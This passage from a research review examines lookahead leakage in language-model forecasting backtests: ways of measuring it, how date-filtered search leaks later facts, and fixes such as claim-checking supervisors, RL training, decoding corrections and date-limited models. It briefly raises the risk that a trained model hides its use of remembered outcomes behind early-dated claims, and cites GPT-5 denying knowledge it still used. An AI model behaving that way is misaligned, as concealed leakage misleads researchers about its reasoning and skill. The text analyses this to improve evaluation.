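The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't fully answer the objection either. Li and colleagues argue that it does, because both models faced the same questions at the same distance from resolution. But DeepSeek's training data ran later, so it contained fresher background knowledge and possibly the outcomes too.

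That comparison is still good evidence that the instruction failed. The stated cutoff of January 2023 also rules out background knowledge from 2024, so DeepSeek's extra months of training data should not have helped it if both models had followed the instruction. The comparison can't show whether the advantage came from remembered outcomes or from other knowledge from after the cutoff.

### How a faint memory inflates a score

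Silent leakage doesn't require a model to remember an outcome clearly. Zhang and Stadie represent its effect as a pull from the honest forecast *h* toward the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

Here *w* is the share of the distance that the forecast moves, from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (full memorization). The resulting improvement in the Brier score is

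(*h* − *y*)² × *w*(2 − *w*)

Take an honest forecast of 0.6 for an event that happens:

| Share of the distance moved | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The Brier score squares the error, so moving a forecast halfway to the truth cuts the penalty to a quarter of its original size and gives 75% of the benefit of full memorization.

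The benefit also depends heavily on how surprising the outcome was. If an honest forecaster would have given 90% to an event that happened, moving the forecast halfway to 100% improves the score by only 0.0075. If the honest forecast was 10%, the same move improves it by about 0.61. A leakage rate that weights both cases equally is therefore a poor measure of how much a backtest overstates a model's skill.

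The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast toward the truth, but models sometimes misremember. Zhang and Stadie tested it in the planted-leakage experiment mentioned earlier, which used two versions of Qwen3.5-35B, one trained on documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other on documents that left them out.

One document per question improved the first version's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies improved it by 0.063. With 64 copies, the score improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest. The formula's prediction was within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions. It was furthest off on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had learned and the formula overstated the benefit.

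The jump method also found the planted leakage, with a jump of 0.052 against 0.012 for the version without outcomes. But the jump exaggerated how much the leakage helped, since the true average benefit was only 0.024 per question. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more inclined to say "no" in general. This hurt it on later questions, where "yes" was more common.

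### Leakage in newer models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to newer models. Their prompts gave each question's resolution date but contained no cutoff instruction, so the results show how much memory helped without such an instruction, but not whether one would have worked.

The jump method compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models that have later training cutoffs. None of the four showed a significant jump at its own training cutoff. The control method, with GPT-5 as the control, also found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 or MiniMax-M3.

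Replacing GPT-5 with the much older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither estimate was significant.

These results don't rule out leakage, because the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model. Several tests could easily have missed an effect as large as the 0.064 gap that Li and colleagues found in six of their models.

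A more sensitive test did find a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the questions resolved, so these forecasts can't reflect knowledge of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with archived ones from its relatives GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5.5's advantage over these models was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its training cutoff than in the 90 days after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

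This result is based on only 60 questions from before the training cutoff. The same test gave a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, which is not the training cutoff of any model involved. No such false jump was larger than 0.048, so the main result stands out, but its exact size is uncertain.

The jump method gave clearer results on programming problems, where other researchers had already documented leakage. After Zhang and Stadie accounted for changes in difficulty, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a solve rate about nine percentage points higher on problems from before their training cutoff than on problems from after it.

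### Prediction markets and cancer trials

Two other studies compare scores before and after training cutoffs, and both show how misleading the comparison can be. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from Polymarket, with no stated cutoff. The average Brier scores were:

| Model | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
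| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |

All six models did worse on the older questions. Leakage would make them do better on those questions, but this result doesn't rule it out. The Qwen models, whose training ended around October 2023, had probably seen few of the outcomes in either set, and they also did worse on the older set. This suggests that the older questions were harder, which could hide some leakage in the Claude models.

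Using Qwen2.5 32B as a control gives at most about 0.01 of leakage for any Claude model, but Qwen is a much weaker forecaster, which makes it a doubtful control. The newer questions also aren't new to every model, because Li, Li and Cong based the dividing dates on the earliest Claude training cutoff instead of the latest. By their figures, only Opus 4.1 had a training cutoff before June 30, 2025, and Sonnet 4.6's was January 2026.

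The choice of questions may explain the contrast with the original gap of about 0.14 on Metaculus questions. The Polymarket set includes hundreds of questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices, and training data may contain little about individual results of that kind.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely Phase 3 cancer trials were to be completed, again with no stated cutoff. The models clearly recalled many of the trials, giving the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them from a description of the design alone.

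Fezzi scored the forecasts by how often a model gave a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 675 trials that had finished before the models' training cutoffs, with one exception for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.899 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. On 136 trials whose status became final from December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff, they scored 0.722 and 0.647 respectively. Someone who compared only the before and after scores would attribute the drop to memory.

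But Claude's training cutoff was June 2026, so it could have seen some of those later outcomes that GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on those trials, but it was only 0.01 there, compared with 0.24 on trials that neither model could have seen. Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and got the opposite result. The evidence is thin, because only nine of the 43 trials that neither model could have seen had stopped early.

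### Measuring recall separately

Another way to look for silent leakage is to measure what a model can recall about each case and check whether its forecasts are better where it recalls more. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this for share prices with Llama 3.3 70B. A separate prompt gives the model only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer.

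The researchers add up the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down". A total near 1 means the model will almost certainly give one of those answers, even without any news to reason from. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The average total fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training cutoff in December 2023.

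The researchers then had the model predict the next day's returns from news headlines. Its predictions worked better for companies and dates with higher recall. A rise of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between prediction and return by about a third. The effect did not appear in 2024, after the training cutoff. This confirms less than it seems to, because recall was close to zero for nearly every case in 2024, which left little variation to test.

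The method also depends on the model answering "unknown" only when it doesn't remember. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives a historical example in which GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome but still produced the correct value.

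## Why prompts alone fall short and what is used with them

A model can deny knowing an outcome and still produce it, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give this as the reason cutoff instructions can't work, and Li and colleagues conclude that prompts change what models write but not the knowledge stored in them.

Unchanged parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the parameters also stay the same when a prompt succeeds, as cutoff prompts often do on simple factual questions. A full explanation would show why a model sometimes uses knowledge it was told to set aside. Researchers have suggested several causes but tested few of them.

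### Proposed causes

Not knowing when events happened can't explain every failure to keep to a stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B could date every historical event in the set from Asai and colleagues, but with the instruction P1 it still answered 28% of the questions wrongly. In those cases it had both the event's date and the cutoff, but failed to apply the cutoff to the event.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that undated training text is part of the cause. This is a conjecture, but the underlying problem is real. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DATEDGPT* that a web page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Missing dates can't explain the failures on events that Llama dated correctly, but they may matter for less prominent facts, such as the month a research paper appeared. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on dated text and one on undated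 text, but no one seems to have published such a test.

Research on how models store dates offers only hints about why they ignore a cutoff. Bai and colleagues found that models represent the year of a person's death vaguely, which would make comparisons with a nearby date unreliable. Asai and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues on "temporal heads", the parts of a model involved in recalling facts tied to a particular time, but locating these parts doesn't explain why a model ignores a cutoff.

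*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* also conjectures that developers rarely include cutoff instructions when they train a model to be an assistant. Outsiders can't check this, because most developers don't publish that training data. Extra training on dated questions reduces visible leakage, but that doesn't show that a lack of such training caused the leakage.

Zhang and Stadie point out that the task is difficult because the same fact is allowed under one stated cutoff and forbidden under another. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, so a model may use that fact when the cutoff is May 2023 but not when it is January 2023. A rule against giving bomb-making instructions, by contrast, stays the same for every question. What counts as forbidden depends on the cutoff by definition, but no experiment has measured how much this contributes to leakage. It also makes deleting facts from a model a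 poor solution, since the next question may need them. Even a complete list of forbidden facts would miss their indirect consequences, such as the postponement of the Tokyo Olympics.

### How later information gets through a search filter

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. For a backtest, researchers limit the search to pages from before the stated cutoff, which should give the model legitimate evidence and make it less likely to rely on memory.

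In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding date-filtered search to Temporal Hint, their prompt that asks for dated evidence, increased leakage. The share of a forecast's reasoning that depended on leaked claims rose from 5.2% to 13.1% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 2.7% to 8.9% for Kimi K2.5 and from 1.0% to 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the control questions, whose outcomes the models could not have learned in training, the share was between 16.7% and 18.5% with search and less than 1% without it, so nearly all of that leakage must have come from the pages the search returned.

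El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected roughly 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. They then had gpt-oss-120b rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

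About a third of the pages contained later information. At least one page gave a strong hint for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. People checked 134 of the ratings and agreed exactly with 76%. Most disagreements were by one level on the scale.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which later information got through:

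- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023, although the cutoff was November 2021.
- **Links to newer stories.** An article from 2016 had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

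Even if a search filter dated every page correctly, the ranking of the results could still leak later information, because search engines rank old pages with systems built on newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

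Leaked pages can make a forecaster look far better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.244 without pages, 0.242 with only clean pages (more than 70 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages that gave strong hints or the answer. Nearly all the benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. The average effect would be smaller in a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer.

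Search doesn't always increase leakage. In a separate study of two Qwen models, Zhang and Stadie found that search increased leakage in four of six comparisons. For Qwen3.5-35B, it reduced the share of late claims from 12.7% to 6.8% when the model ranked stocks and from 11.9% to 3.7% when it estimated salaries. With search, the model may sometimes draw on retrieved pages instead of its memory.

### TimeSPEC: checking what the search brings in

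Zhang and colleagues designed a system called TimeSPEC to keep the evidence from a search while removing the leaks. It works in five steps:

1. A model searches with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, splits the reasons into single claims and rejects any that became public after the stated cutoff.
3. If it rejects any, the system runs different searches and writes a new draft.
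4. The supervisor checks the new draft in the same way.
5. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed either check.

The supervisor sorts claims into nine types. Two are always acceptable, two always count as leaks, and the other five need a date. The table compares date-filtered search alone with TimeSPEC.

| Model | Leaked share, older questions | Average Brier score, older questions | Leaked share, control questions |
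|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% → 1.8% | 0.146 → 0.161 | 16.7% → 3.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9% → 1.0% | 0.122 → 0.126 | 17.0% → 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% → 0.8% | 0.158 → 0.161 | 18.5% → 4.2% |

The checks removed most of the leakage and made the forecasts slightly less accurate, as one would expect if leaked information had been improving them. Some later information still got through on the control questions.

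Only Qwen's results clearly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that search and checking are both necessary. Compared with Self-Correction, which checks claims without searching, TimeSPEC improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.201 to 0.161, with about the same amount of leakage. Kimi's results improved slightly on both measures, and Claude's were practically identical with either method.

TimeSPEC was more useful for estimating basketball salaries. Qwen's accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.635 with Temporal Hint to 0.695 with TimeSPEC, and the share of its reasoning that depended on leaks fell from 58.5% to 12.8%. The search could find earlier contracts for comparable players, which are good evidence.

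Date-filtered search without checks scored 0.889 on the same task, with a leaked share of 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference of 0.194 as the amount by which leakage inflated the score, but part of it could come from valid evidence that the supervisor rejected by mistake. They describe the difference as largest for share rankings, yet they report a difference of only 0.111 there.

The TimeSPEC paper also describes the method's last step as "closed-world" because the prompt contains only the question and approved claims. But, as with Self-Correction, the model that writes the final forecast still has what it learned in training. The paper acknowledges that TimeSPEC blocks leaked information without removing it, and that its measure of leakage misses silent leakage. The extra searches and model calls also make TimeSPEC slower and more expensive than a prompt alone.

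### TEMPO: training a model to respect the date

TimeSPEC has to repeat its checks for every question. With TEMPO, Zhang and Stadie instead train the model to follow whatever cutoff the prompt states. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Each answer contains a list of dated claims, some reasoning and a prediction. A checker adjusts implausible dates and counts the claims from after the stated cutoff. If even one answer in the group contains a late claim, every answer is scored only on leakage:

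reward = exp(−0.5 × number of late claims)

An answer scores 1 with no late claims, about 0.61 with one, and about 0.37 with two. Accuracy affects the reward only when no answer in the group contains a late claim. Zhang and Stadie keep accuracy separate from the penalty for late claims because differences in accuracy would outweigh that penalty in a combined score.

This condition is strict. If each of the eight answers in a group has a 10% chance of containing a leak, only 43% of groups (0.9⁸) would be clean. If the chance falls to 1%, 92% would be. Training therefore shifts from removing leaks to improving accuracy without a preset schedule. When Qwen3.5 began training on salaries, no group was clean, but by the end 81% were.

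Zhang and Stadie trained Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B separately for each of three tasks, which took about six hours per model and task. After training, the share of late claims fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Each cell in the table gives that share, followed by accuracy on the task. The last column gives the untrained model's accuracy on other questions whose outcomes it could not have known.

| Task and model | Temporal Hint | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | Unknown outcomes |
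|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rankings, Qwen3 | 5.4%, 0.584 | 1.7%, 0.517 | 2.5%, 0.625 | 0.476 |
| Share rankings, Qwen3.5 | 12.7%, 0.690 | 1.5%, 0.590 | 2.4%, 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries, Qwen3 | 8.1%, 0.607 | 2.6%, 0.638 | 3.7%, 0.658 | 0.454 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 11.9%, 0.558 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Court rulings, Qwen3 | 2.2%, 0.757 | 0.1%, 0.824 | 0.7%, 0.804 | 0.707 |
| Court rulings, Qwen3.5 | 2.1%, 0.675 | 0.8%, 0.811 | 0.6%, 0.741 | 0.647 |

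TimeSPEC left fewer post-cutoff claims than TEMPO in five of the six cases, and each method was more accurate in three of them. TEMPO's trained model has the practical advantage of needing only one reply and no search.

However, TEMPO's reward could teach a model to hide leakage as well as to avoid it. The training questions concern events from before March 2025, so the models may remember many of the outcomes. A model gets the highest reward if it moves its prediction toward a remembered outcome and lists only early claims.

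Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models are genuinely forecasting because they outscore untrained models. But the untrained models answered different questions, so running the trained models on those questions would be a better test.

The share rankings are a reason for doubt. The test again covers December 2019 to June 2020, when an unforeseeable pandemic drove returns, yet both trained models scored about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. They may have learned sound general rules about which companies do well, but their training questions on shares covered July 2020 to June 2024, so training also taught them about returns from after the test's cutoff.

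The method also requires dated questions for each task and access to a model's parameters. The experiments don't show whether a model trained on one task would stay within a cutoff on another.

### Correcting the model as it writes

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model unchanged and adjust its choice of words. A language model gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a score. Their method runs two small models alongside the large one, the first trained on material to forget and the second on material to keep. It then changes each score:

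new score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "Activision" a score of 5 and "Discord" a score of 4. If the forget model gives "Activision" a 6 and the keep model gives it a 3, then with α = 1 the corrected score for "Activision" is 2. If the two small models give "Discord" equal scores, its score stays at 4 and it becomes the more likely choice.

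Merchant and Levy tested this on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using two 4-billion-parameter versions to correct it. From 294 large mergers, they kept 41 that the large model usually recalled and the small one mostly did not. The prompt placed the model at the end of the year before a merger and asked which companies the buyer might consider. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named the actual target. It did little damage to general knowledge, and the score on the MMLU exam fell from 77.9% to 77.6%. The score fell to 75.1% with a version of the correction that bans the words on which the small models disagree most.

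Although the method is meant for backtesting, this experiment did not test a cutoff. Merchant and Levy assigned alternate mergers to two sets, so each contained early and late deals, and had the model forget one set at a time. The results show that the method can suppress a list of known events. Suppressing everything after 2015 would be much harder because it would require small models that capture the general difference between earlier and later knowledge.

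The small models also have to predict the same format as the large one. If the large model is about to output a company's name while a small model predicts a ticker symbol, the difference between the scores can be noise. With these model sizes, the correction adds about 30% to the computation for each word. It also needs the large model's full list of scores, which commercial services generally don't provide.

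### Models trained only on older text

The surest way to keep facts from after the cutoff out of a model's answers is to leave them out of its training data. Yan and colleagues trained DatedGPT, a set of twelve models with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, which took roughly 2,000 hours of processor time. The researchers selected pages by the year a crawler saved them, so a page may have been written before its labeled year but not after it.

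Training the models as assistants could have taught them things from after their cutoff, since people or newer models write most instruction data. Yan and colleagues had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions and answers based on pages from each year. A script then rejected any pair with words that were not on the source page, except for a fixed list of connecting words. This left about 60,000 pairs per year.

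Researchers can use the models to measure how much later training data helps in a backtest. Yan and colleagues used them to label 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When they used a model with data only up to the year before each headline, an increase of one standard deviation in its signal went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When they used the 2024 model for every year, the figure was 0.330, about a sixth more.

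Yan and colleagues emphasize a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points, which measures how well the difference between the two models' labels predicts returns, not how much the backtest overstated returns. The 2024 model also does slightly better than the 2013 one on general tests, so its advantage may not all come from leakage.

The main drawback is the models' limited capability. The DatedGPT models score about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four options for each question. Researchers can use them to show that leakage exists, but not to measure how well a far more capable model would have forecast the same events. Training a leading model this way for every cutoff would be extremely expensive, and Merchant and Levy note that there may not be enough old text, because developers collected much of today's training data recently.

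### Hiding names and dates

A method that takes less work is to remove anything in the input that identifies the company or period. If the model can't recognize the case, it can't recall the outcome from its training.

Models can often recognize a text even after identifying details are removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of company earnings calls with names, places, dates and numbers replaced by placeholders. From one that described delayed shipments, a large order and "political events" in an unnamed place, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

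A model that can't name the masked company might still recognize the industry or the state of the economy, so failing to name it wouldn't prove that masking had worked. Masking can also remove information that an honest forecaster would need. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that if the forecasts are then poor, nobody can tell whether the model lacks skill or the researcher hid too much. Masking isn't an option for many forecasting questions. For example, a question about whether Finland will join NATO makes little sense with the names removed.

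Masking can still improve results for a different reason. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which anonymized headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, even for the period the model's training data covered. The model's general impressions of well-known companies seem to have hurt its forecasts more than its knowledge of later returns helped them.

### Using only questions from after the training cutoff

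A model cannot have memorized the outcome of a question that resolves after its training cutoff, but there are few such questions, and most have short forecast horizons. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the published cutoff and the first question, or starting from the model's release date, because published cutoffs are unreliable.

Date-filtered search can still leak the answer, as it did on the control questions used to test TimeSPEC. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a researcher uses it in 2025 because the answer is already known, the answer has to be "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used forecasting set. They propose including only questions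 for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

Testing a model on only a few later questions is not a useful check on a backtest either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that in a small sample, real skill and undetected memorization can produce results that no statistical test can tell apart.

### Whether to use older questions at all

Li and colleagues advise against testing forecasters on events from before the training cutoff. They recommend questions that resolve after the cutoffs of all the models being tested, or benchmarks that keep adding new questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues agree, and also accept models trained only on older text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* argues that backtests "need not be discarded" if researchers can estimate the leakage and correct the score, using the jump in error at a known training cutoff or a suitable control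 model.

Both sides agree that a prompt doesn't make a backtest valid. They disagree about whether anyone can measure the remaining leakage well enough to correct for it. If someone could, Li and colleagues' main objection would be much weaker.

So far, the correction works better in theory than in practice. Extending the jump at a training cutoff to older events assumes that performance without leakage follows a predictable trend, and this assumption failed on the programming problems in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. It is also hard to find a well-matched control model. The researchers used a rule set in advance to choose GPT-5 as the control for Qwen3.5-35B, but the pair failed a later check for matching trends. Small models such as DatedGPT are unlikely to be better controls, because a control that is too weak tends to make leakage look larger than it is.

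The clearest sign of leakage they found in GPT-5.5, a recent forecasting model, applies only near its training cutoff, and they don't use it to correct for leakage on older questions. They leave comparing a well-matched pair of models with different training cutoffs to future work.

The advice from Li and colleagues is therefore safer for supporting a claim that a model forecasts as well as people do. It is less helpful for forecasts several years ahead, because no questions of that kind have resolved since a new model's training cutoff. For these forecasts, a corrected backtest with a wide margin of error is better than an uncorrected one, provided the researcher reports how well the control matched.

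### When a prompt is still worth using

A prompt is a reasonable choice when a leak of later knowledge would be an ordinary mistake rather than a threat to a measurement. A history teacher might want a chatbot to answer as if it were 1990, or a novelist might want a character who knows nothing after 1945. Cutoff prompts do fairly well on direct questions about facts that have changed, and restating the cutoff takes only a sentence. Of the prompts Asai and colleagues tested, restating the cutoff and then recalling dated facts worked best overall.

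Some tasks hardly need a cutoff, because later knowledge wouldn't change the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of extracting a company's name or a figure from a document. They warn that many tasks only look this simple. A model judging the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market may call it negative because its training data covered the 2008 crash, even if readers at the time would have found the article optimistic.

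In a backtest, a prompt is a useful first safeguard, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The instruction tested by Li and colleagues closed about half of the gap between older and newer questions. With commercial models, researchers usually can't change the parameters or adjust the scores of individual words, so they have to rely on prompts, checks on the model's claims and control over search results. A sensible prompt would explicitly forbid later knowledge, make the model restate the cutoff, and ask for dated evidence that a separate step can check.
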